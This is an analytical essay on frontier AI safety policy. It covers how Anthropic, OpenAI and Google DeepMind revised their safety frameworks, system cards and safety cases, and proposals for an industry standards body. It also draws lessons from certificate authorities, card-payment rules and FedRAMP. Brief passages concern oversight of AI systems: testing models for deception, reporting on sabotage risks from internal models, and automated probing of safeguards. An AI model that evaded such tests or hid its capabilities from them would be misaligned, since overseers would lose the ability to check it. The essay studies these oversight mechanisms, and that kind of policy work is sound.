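Anthropic's policy has always allowed it to loosen its rules in response to others' actions. In 2023 it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research group, trace this history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that under the old policy Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

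The new version also reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models until its safeguards match its rivals', but only if it has strong evidence that every rival with a similar model can make a strong case for safety. The promise does not apply if even one of those rivals cannot make that case. Anthropic separately promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

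In April 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported that this could extend to releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and made its own adoption of them partly dependent on what others did.

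These clauses address a real problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has fallen short, so if all three leading developers reason this way, each can point to the others and none has to stop.

### Learning or erosion

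There is good evidence that some of the revisions reflect experience. Anthropic found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that it had a reason not to admit reaching a threshold when the consequences were very expensive. Williams and Freund accept the second point. Other parts of the policy worked. Anthropic built better classifiers because it had to meet ASL-3, and some other companies adopted similar ones.

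The Roadmap has produced at least one early result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programmes combined. It announced in October that an automated system had done this, nearly three months before the deadline (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Because Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result, this is better evidence of effort than of success.

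People who see the change as erosion point to the dropped promise to pause. Under a passage of the 2023 policy quoted by PC Gamer, the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund were initially unhappy that this promise was gone, but they came to a more positive view, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise nobody expected the company to honour. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like Risk Reports.

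Neither explanation covers every change. Companies revised their tests and definitions largely because the old ones did not work, and some of the new versions are stricter. They weakened their promises to stop largely because of competition, which Anthropic gives as its reason.

The threshold for automated AI research is an example of both processes. In the July 2026 policy, the threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, better hardware and methods normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, so a doubled pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic had already changed the wording in February and April. The July revision ruled out a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace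 of progress stays the same because other sources of progress are slowing.

Anthropic soon reported meeting the threshold, even with its narrower wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the research threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that the model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one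 is about a model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

Under the policy it replaced in February, Anthropic had promised that once its models could do the work of a junior researcher, it would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now promises to keep central records of its AI development, carry out ambitious security research and publish an externally reviewed Risk Report, but it does not promise to stop development.

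On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). This is the strongest evidence against the view that safety commitments have simply eroded, because Anthropic held back products nine months after deleting its promise to pause. But the pause is voluntary, so the company can end it when it chooses. Stopping releases also does not prevent a company from using stronger models internally to speed up its research, which is the danger this threshold was meant to catch. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

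### System cards

A second template, the system card, spread alongside the frameworks. It is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. It grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019 as a short summary of what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in March 2023. By then system cards also covered dangerous abilities. Anthropic now publishes system cards too, while Google still calls its reports model cards.

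System cards include details that the frameworks leave out. OpenAI's framework, for instance, contains very little about the company's tests, so readers have to look in the system card to learn how OpenAI decided that a model was below a threshold.

Developers have sometimes released models without a card or published the card weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, having described the first release as experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. Google relied on its own definition of a release, and OpenAI on its own definition of a frontier model. Companies could use such definitions to delay or avoid publishing a card even under a rule that required one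 with every new model. A better rule would set the deadline from the date when people outside the company can first use the model.

Another gap is that companies normally publish a card only when they release a model. Developers now use their strongest models internally first, sometimes for months, and a model that is helping to build its successor can be dangerous before any customer sees it. Anthropic aims to address this with its Risk Reports. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders therefore still depend on the company's judgement to learn that such a model exists.

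### Same headings, different tests

In a little over two years, the number of companies with safety frameworks grew from one to twelve, but the frameworks' contents remain hard to compare. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) reviewed the criticisms researchers had made by then, including that the thresholds were loose enough for reasonable people to disagree about whether a model had crossed them, and that the policies differed too much to check against one another. Some researchers had given the frameworks low grades. Pistillo gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, from OpenAI's 2023 framework. The 2025 version replaced this phrase with "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and a fixed baseline, which is better, but a tester still has to decide what is meaningful.

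Pistillo proposes to replace the broad thresholds with a shared list of smaller skills that a model would need first. Developers could agree on a preliminary list through the Frontier Model Forum, and formal bodies such as ISO could then standardise it. A tester could check a small skill more easily than a broad ability, and companies would at least be measuring the same thing. But a model that lacks one skill on the list may reach the same result another way, so the list would need frequent revision, and ISO's procedures are not suited to that.

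The same thing has happened with safety cases, which appear in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that AI researchers had borrowed the name and the basic idea but usually applied them only at the end, to argue that a finished model could go on sale. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. Test flights without a crash are not enough to show that an aircraft is safe. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

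A company adopting the template can copy the steps and headings from any of the leading companies. It will need to do more original work on the threshold, starting with a fixed baseline and a worked example of one model just above the threshold and another just below. It should also have a second laboratory repeat its tests before relying on them, much as the IETF asked for two independent programs before it promoted a protocol.

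## Setting up an industry body: members, money and votes

Companies often set up an industry body to agree on shared rules, such as how to run a test so that a rival laboratory can repeat it. The body can write rules that no single company controls, and it can start work long before a formal committee would. Its founders have to decide who may join, who pays, how members reach decisions, what they publish and who checks that members follow the rules. These choices need care because the people who benefit from the first version usually get to vote on any change.

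### A volunteer body for cloud security

While AWS was writing advice for its own customers, few people were writing advice that applied to every cloud provider. In late 2008, two security specialists, Jim Reavis and Nils Puhlmann, proposed a group to write such advice, which became the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. Its volunteers published their first guidance in April 2009 and a fuller version that December, about six years before the ISO and IEC code of practice.

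The volunteers could move quickly partly because providers did not have to follow their advice, and so had little reason to fight over wording they disliked.

In 2010 the Alliance turned the advice into the Cloud Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet of security requirements. Each row describes one precaution, and the Alliance lists the clauses in older standards that call for it, so a provider with an ISO certificate can reuse much of its evidence. The fourth version, from 2021, has 197 precautions in 17 subject areas and shows whether the provider, the customer or both normally take each one. AWS had already divided responsibilities this way for its own services, but it does not own the Alliance's document.

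The Alliance published a version for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, in July 2025. It has 243 precautions in 18 areas, mostly about how an organisation secures and manages its AI systems, and covers dangers such as poisoned training data and stolen models. A developer could take every precaution and still not know whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, so the matrix complements the frontier safety frameworks but can't replace them.

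### Who may join, and who pays

Individuals can join the Cloud Security Alliance for free and help write its documents, while companies pay for membership. Open membership brings in people who have seen different failures and makes the documents easier to defend to outsiders. It also admits members who gain from delay, such as IBM on the OSI committees.

A small, closed group can share secrets. If an AI developer finds a jailbreak that works on every company's models, telling five trusted rivals is much safer than posting it to a public mailing list. A closed group can also agree faster, but outsiders have to trust that it is fair. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, admits only companies that build the most advanced models, whereas the Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed its own guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes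 SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

A body can write its rules in the open and keep a smaller group for dangerous details. The founders should say which subjects belong to the smaller group, or members will be tempted to move embarrassing subjects there too.

Every source of money has a drawback. Equal fees keep a body from depending on its largest member, but fees low enough for a start-up will not raise much. Fees based on members' size raise more but make the body depend on a few companies. Selling certificates brings in a steady income but gives the body a reason not to fail too many of the customers it assesses. Government money avoids these problems but can run out at short notice, as nearly happened to the CVE programme in April 2025.

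An AI body has fewer funding options, because testing the strongest models takes expensive computing power and staff whom the developers also want to hire. Industry will probably have to pay most of the cost. The founders can limit the harm to the body's independence by using a formula to fix each company's contribution for several years, so that a company cannot cut its payment after a bad test result.

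### Why consensus slows as the stakes rise

The economist Timothy Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether committees move slowly because members hold out when they have more money to gain from winning. Committees themselves often blame difficult technology. He used the IETF's public archives from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became a business and the share of IETF participants who came from companies rose from roughly half to over 80 percent.

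Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. He measured delay as the number of days from a draft's first submission to its last revision. Drafts that became Proposed Standards, the first stage of approval, took 774 days on average.

He measured commercial conflict with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on each working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before a draft arrived. A high share suggests that companies are close to selling products based on the technology, so a decision is more likely to favour one of them over another.

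Simply comparing working groups would be misleading, because companies may join the groups with the hardest technical problems. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the informational and experimental notes that the IETF also publishes. These notes go through the same process, often in the same working group, but do not receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If hard technology were the cause of the delays, groups full of companies would be slow with both kinds of document. He found that standards took steadily longer as the share of companies rose from 60 to 100 percent, while the notes hardly slowed.

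In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to a standard's development. Participation rose by about 30 points, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. Comparing only documents from the same working group gave 5.4 days per point. Simcoe also worried that authors might move a controversial draft off the standards track to avoid a fight, so he inferred each author's original intention by counting words such as MUST and SHOULD in the first draft. This correction gave 12.3 days per point. Commercial conflict therefore probably slowed standards by somewhere between five months and a year.

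Commercial conflict explained only part of the slowdown. Standards took 49 days longer with each passing year, but the unendorsed documents also took 31 days longer, so much of the increase had causes that affected both. Company participation had the largest effect on protocols close to new applications, where companies had products to protect, and almost no effect in some other areas. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer than the comparison would predict. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to bargain with, since a large company can give way on one protocol in return for support on another.

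### The cost of waiting for the other side

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, an economic model by Farrell and Simcoe, treats a deadlocked committee as a war of attrition. The two sides can neither pay each other to agree nor blend their proposals, so each waits for the other to give up.

A simplified case shows why higher stakes mean longer delays. Suppose two companies back rival proposals of equal quality. Winning is worth $12 million more than losing, and each month of delay costs each company $1 million. In equilibrium, each company finds waiting another month exactly as attractive as giving in, so the chance that its rival gives in during that month must be 1 in 12, because 1/12 × $12 million equals the $1 million cost of waiting. The chance that one of them gives in is therefore about 2 in 12 each month, and the expected delay is 12/(2 × 1) = 6 months.

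If the stake doubles to $24 million, the expected delay doubles to 12 months. With the original $12 million stake, the two companies together lose $2 million a month over the expected six-month delay, for a total of $12 million, which is everything the winner stood to gain.

Farrell and Simcoe study a harder case in which each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. Waiting has some value here because the side with the better proposal tends to hold out longer. They find that choosing a proposal at random straight away can be better or worse than letting the sides hold out until one gives in. Letting a neutral person break deadlocks can improve on both, even if that person can't tell which proposal is better. They find that reducing each side's private interest in winning shortens the delay and can encourage people to write better proposals.

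In Simcoe's model of the IETF, members can make concessions, such as licensing a patent cheaply. Delay is wasteful in that model only when members have conflicting interests and find concessions costly. An industry body should therefore make concessions easy. For instance, if an AI body adopts one company's test, that company could give its rivals the code and some staff time to get it running.

Safety rules are harder to agree on than either model predicts, because the company that would have to spend the most on a new precaution can save money every month the rule is late, and so has no reason to give in. Founders can change this by agreeing on a default before any rule is in dispute. They might decide, for example, that if the committee misses its deadline, the strictest practice any member already follows will bind everyone. Some companies would refuse to join on those terms, so the default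 may have to be milder, but it should still be worse for a stalling company than a reasonable compromise.

### Choosing a decision rule

| Rule | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Members are more likely to follow a rule they accepted | People who gain from delay can wait |
| Simple majority | Fast, and outsiders can see who won | Members who lose the vote may leave a voluntary body |
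| Separate majorities for each interest group | No group can impose a rule on another | Each group can block everything |
| Founders keep the final say | Quick and consistent | Everyone else has to trust the founders |
| Consensus, then a neutral person decides | Members have time to argue, but not for ever | Members will fight over who appoints the neutral person |

The CA/Browser Forum, which writes rules for website certificates, requires separate majorities of certificate issuers and browser makers. The card networks keep control of the council that writes security rules for card payments.

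For safety rules, the last option in the table, a neutral person with a deadline, looks best. It limits the harm from a war of attrition and still gives members a chance to show that a proposal is flawed. The neutral person does not need to be the best technical expert in the room, but someone who understood nothing would be easy to mislead.

The choice also depends on what the rule is for. Members can safely adopt advice by loose consensus, as the Cloud Security Alliance's volunteers did. They need a stricter procedure once a rule can keep a product off the market, because the losers will challenge in court how the body reached its decision.

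### What to publish, and who checks

An industry body should publish its rules for free, since charging for copies helped to hold OSI back. It should also publish the main objections it has not answered, so that outsiders can see what the members argued about. Tests need more care, because developers can train models to pass them if the body publishes the exact questions, but nobody can find its mistakes if it publishes nothing. It can publish the method, keep the current questions secret, and release questions when it replaces them, except those that would help an attacker.

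Deciding whether to publish results is harder. Companies will be more honest with a body that keeps their failures private, but customers need to know which companies failed. The Cloud Security Alliance began by publishing what companies were willing to disclose about themselves. In 2011 it launched a public registry called STAR, where it posts providers' answers to a questionnaire based on the Cloud Controls Matrix. At the registry's first level, no outsider checks whether the answers are true.

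In 2013 the Alliance added a second level, which requires an outside audit of the provider, usually as an extension of an ISO certificate or an accountant's security report. The provider chooses and pays the auditor. Because the first level costs little more than staff time, outsiders have probably checked only a minority of the registry's entries. Being listed proves only that the provider filled in a form, so a buyer has to check the entry's level.

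In 2025 the Alliance introduced an AI tool that grades the first-level answers, and it also extended the registry to AI services. The grading tool can catch a vague or incomplete answer, but it can't inspect a company's systems.

Self-assessment was still a reasonable place to start, because few auditors knew the Cloud Controls Matrix in 2011 and a company that published a false answer risked trouble with customers and regulators. But the Alliance never made the second level compulsory. A body that wants outside checks should announce at the start when self-assessments will expire, because by the time auditors are available, its members will be used to doing without them.

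### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its founders limited membership to companies that developed and deployed frontier models and could show a commitment to safety. They also created an AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the companies and charitable donors, to pay for research outside the laboratories.

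The Forum mainly produces papers and runs an arrangement for sharing information. Its staff and members have written about how to test for dangerous abilities, what a safety framework should contain, how to set thresholds and how to use outside assessors. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. This sharing is useful work for a small group, since the companies could hardly do it in public, but it is hard to judge because outsiders can't see what the members have shared or whether anyone acted on it.

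The Forum does not inspect or punish its members. Its papers have made the companies' vocabulary more alike, but their commitments still differ. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI, both founders, word their biological thresholds differently. To make the same commitment, members would need to write a common threshold and accept someone else's judgement on whether a model had crossed it, which is a much larger concession than contributing to a paper.

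### From a supervised body to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to create an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, American brokers, under a government regulator's supervision.

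Hassabis described a process with several steps.

1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "frontier-class". The same rule would apply to foreign models and to those that anyone can download.
2. The developer would share a frontier-class model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and look for signs of deception.
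4. It would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret ones.
5. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He had reason to want fixed rules, because in June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

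Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body but did not take it beyond a draft. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft lacked support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

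The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. On 24 September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

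According to 李, the companies want the Authority to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, and several members thought it might lack the resources to keep up.

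Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. As far as public reports show, the Authority was still a plan in early December, with no announced launch, chief executive or budget.

### What FINRA has that the Authority would not

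FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, gets its power from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it later required almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to one. An expelled broker usually loses the right to do business with the public, so members obey rules they voted against.

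| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Plan reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | A new body set up by the United States | An agreement among companies |
| Supervisor | SEC, which approves most rule changes and can overturn penalties | The US government | None |
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law | Any developer of a frontier-class model, voluntarily at first | Undecided |
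| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Keeping a model off the US market, once tests are compulsory | Not yet set out |

A president can issue an executive order telling agencies to work with a private body, but only Congress could give that body powers like FINRA's. Under an executive order alone, the federal version of the Authority might therefore have begun with a supervisor and few powers.

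Supervision also has limits. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm but did not uncover his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. FINRA had authority over only part of the business. An AI body would have a similar gap if it tested models before public release but had no access to those a company used internally, and Hassabis's timetable starts from release.

AI executives have offered the G7 countries a shared system of standards under American leadership. Judging by its title, the Brookings article *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* supports accepting the offer if governments can enforce the standards. Three bills in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and two would rely on independent organisations to check the models.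 A private Authority could become one of those organisations, but the regulator would have the power to stop a release.

### Cartel, constitution and capture

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was about who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Cohere and Meta compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, but these interests don't make the objection wrong.

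Hassabis's proposal exempts models below the frontier, so start-ups and universities would not have to pay for testing, and any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model. But a company that crosses the threshold in 2028 would face rules that its competitors wrote in 2026. An Authority run by three producers would also break the American Society for Testing Materials' old rule against producer majorities. It could meet that rule by giving voting seats to smaller developers, business customers and outside scientists.

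If rival companies agree to hold back their products, an American court may treat the agreement as illegal under competition law, whatever their reasons. Simcoe notes that a 2004 law spares registered standards organisations from triple damages in such cases, but it does not make the agreement lawful. Courts have largely shielded FINRA's supervised conduct from these claims because Congress put the SEC in charge of it. Without a supervisor, the Authority would have difficulty using the most important power in Hassabis's proposal, the coordinated slowdown.

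The constitutional objection applies to a compulsory version of the body. American courts do not let Congress hand government power to a private group that no agency supervises. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A purely voluntary Authority avoids the problem because it has no government power. A compulsory one would need an agency that can review its rules and penalties before they take effect, which would slow decisions that may be urgent.

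The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which a body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. The leading laboratories would supply most of the money, and Hassabis expects the body to write its first tests in consultation with them. Experienced people are also scarce. 李's list of possible scientific advisers includes Paul Christiano, although he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and already advises CAISI. It also includes Beth Barnes, whose organisation, METR, already reviews the laboratories' safety work. The list was tentative, and the working group had not yet approached everyone on it.

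Hassabis's main safeguards are an independent majority on the board and secret tests that the laboratories have not seen. Both would help, but the board also needs its own budget, and the staff need access to models before the developers decide which ones to submit. A rule against moving straight from the Authority to a member company would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer, but would make recruitment harder. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a more basic criticism to The Information, that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry without solving the problem.

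The government has asked for some of the same work on a shorter timetable. Six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and the Authority's three founders, promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Authority was supposed to decide who is qualified to do these audits, but the companies will have chosen their auditors and written the contracts before it exists. If it launches in 2027, those contracts may already be the template for later audits.

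## Making a voluntary norm bind: gatekeepers, contracts and public pledges

Members of an industry body may ignore its rules. Without a statute, the pressure to comply can come from a gatekeeper such as a browser maker, a contract with a bank or customer, or a company's own public promise. Gatekeepers and contracts have long been used in web security, card payments and government purchasing, while AI safety has relied mostly on promises.

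### Browsers and website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, which links its web address to an encryption key and is digitally signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser accepts the certificate only if it trusts that authority. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the most important lists of trusted authorities. If they drop an authority, visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning, so the customers leave.

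Any trusted authority can sign a certificate for almost any address, so one careless authority endangers every site. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but did not warn the public. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which Google had programmed to accept only certain authorities for its own sites. By then someone had used the false Google certificate on connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

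Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. Outside auditors had approved it, yet investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found no antivirus software on the servers they examined and an administrator password that was easy to guess. The loss of trust also hurt the many Dutch government sites that relied on DigiNotar, and Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request.

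The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers have met since 2005, adopted its Baseline Requirements in November 2011. Its members had begun drafting them before the attack. An authority must check that an applicant controls the web address, limit how long each certificate lasts and cancel faulty ones quickly. The Forum can't punish anyone, but browser makers enforced the rules by requiring every authority that wanted to stay on their lists of trusted authorities to comply and undergo a yearly audit.

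Audits had missed DigiNotar's problems, so browser makers added ways for outsiders to catch mistakes. Mozilla expects a certificate authority that breaks a rule to publish a report on what happened and why, and anyone can question the report. Since 2018 Chrome has also rejected new certificates that don't appear in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never asked for.

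Symantec was a much harder case than DigiNotar, because in early 2015 it had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates, by Google's count. That year Google caught it issuing test certificates for Google's own addresses without permission. In March 2017 Google said that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the figure exaggerated and admitted to 127 faulty certificates. Google still decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, but in stages until October 2018 to give websites time to switch. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017.

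Browser makers could act because they had public evidence, websites could buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, and the browser makers lost little by dropping a certificate authority. But nobody elected them, and Google both makes the most popular browser and owns a certificate authority. An authority that thinks Google has treated it unfairly would probably go out of business before it could prove it.

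### Apple overrules a vote

A stolen or wrongly issued certificate is dangerous until it expires, since browsers often fail to notice that an authority has cancelled it. In September 2019 the Forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but the proposal also needed two thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities. It failed, with 11 authorities in favour and 20 against.

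In February 2020 Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days. Few websites could risk losing iPhone users, and buying a separate certificate for everyone else made no sense. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the CA/Browser Forum then added it to the Baseline Requirements. The browser makers had lost the Forum's vote on the change, but they got the limit adopted within a year because they controlled the browsers.

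In April 2025 the Forum approved another proposal from Apple, which lowers the maximum certificate lifetime in steps. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. This time 25 authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. They were probably less enthusiastic than the vote suggests, because they had learned in 2020 that browser makers could impose a limit anyway. They also had less reason to object, since software could now renew certificates automatically and some authorities were selling it. Organisations with old equipment that needs manual renewal will bear much of the burden, and they have no vote in the Forum.

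### How encryption became normal

Browser makers also used their position to change how websites behave. According to Google, Chrome users loaded between 30 and 45 percent of pages over encrypted connections in 2015, depending on their operating system. The share reached 95 to 99 percent around 2020 and has hardly changed since. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, reported that the encrypted share of Firefox page loads rose from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020.

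Several changes that favoured web encryption overlapped. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance gave companies a reason to encrypt. In 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates that a website's software could obtain and renew automatically. Large hosting companies also switched on encryption for their customers. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

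Nobody can say how much each change contributed, but much of the growth came before Chrome's broadest warning. For anyone who wants to copy the method, it matters that site owners had a free and almost effortless way to comply before the penalty became serious. Encryption only keeps outsiders from reading the connection, and fraudsters' websites use it too.

### Card payments: rules passed down by contract

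Card networks rely on contracts, whereas a browser maker doesn't need one with a website. Visa, Mastercard and the other networks have contracts with banks, and the banks have contracts with the shops whose card payments they process. In December 2004 the networks combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent across public networks and testing systems regularly.

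If a shop breaks the rules, the card network can fine the shop's bank, and the bank's contract usually lets it recover the money from the shop. The networks don't publish a full list of penalties, but widely reported figures run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month. A breach can cost far more, since the networks also charge for reissuing cards and for fraud. The bank can also stop processing the shop's payments. Large shops must hire an approved assessor to inspect them every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

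Several companies suffered large thefts soon after passing an assessment:

- Hannaford, an American supermarket chain, lost about 4.2 million card numbers. It received its certificate in February 2008, at about the time it learned of the theft.
- Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for other businesses, passed in April 2008. Thieves took around 130 million card numbers from it that year.
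- Target, another American retailer, passed in September 2013 and lost about 40 million card numbers that November and December.

Visa argued in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, since an assessor sees a company for only a few weeks and its defences can slip afterwards. But investigators will nearly always find some broken requirement after a theft, so the argument would protect the standard's reputation even if the standard were useless. It also shifts the blame to the breached company, much as AWS's division of duties shifted the blame for exposed storage to its customers.

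Better evidence comes from Verizon, whose staff assess companies against the standard. Verizon found that 55.4 percent of the organisations it checked in 2016 were still fully compliant between yearly assessments, compared with 27.9 percent in 2019. Many companies evidently prepared for the assessment and then let their compliance lapse. The figures don't show whether the standard reduced theft, which would require a comparison with similar companies that didn't follow it.

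The networks had more measurable success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at an American shop that couldn't read chips, the shop's side generally bore the loss instead of the bank that had issued the card. Shops could see without an assessor that a new card reader would save them money. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76 percent at shops that had upgraded. Total fraud fell by less because some criminals moved to online shopping, where a chip doesn't help.

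### FedRAMP: the government as a customer

A large buyer can make a norm a condition of purchase. The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, in December 2011 so that agencies would not each have to inspect the same cloud service. A provider follows security controls that NIST publishes, more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity. An accredited assessor, whom the provider usually pays, tests the controls. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the evidence.

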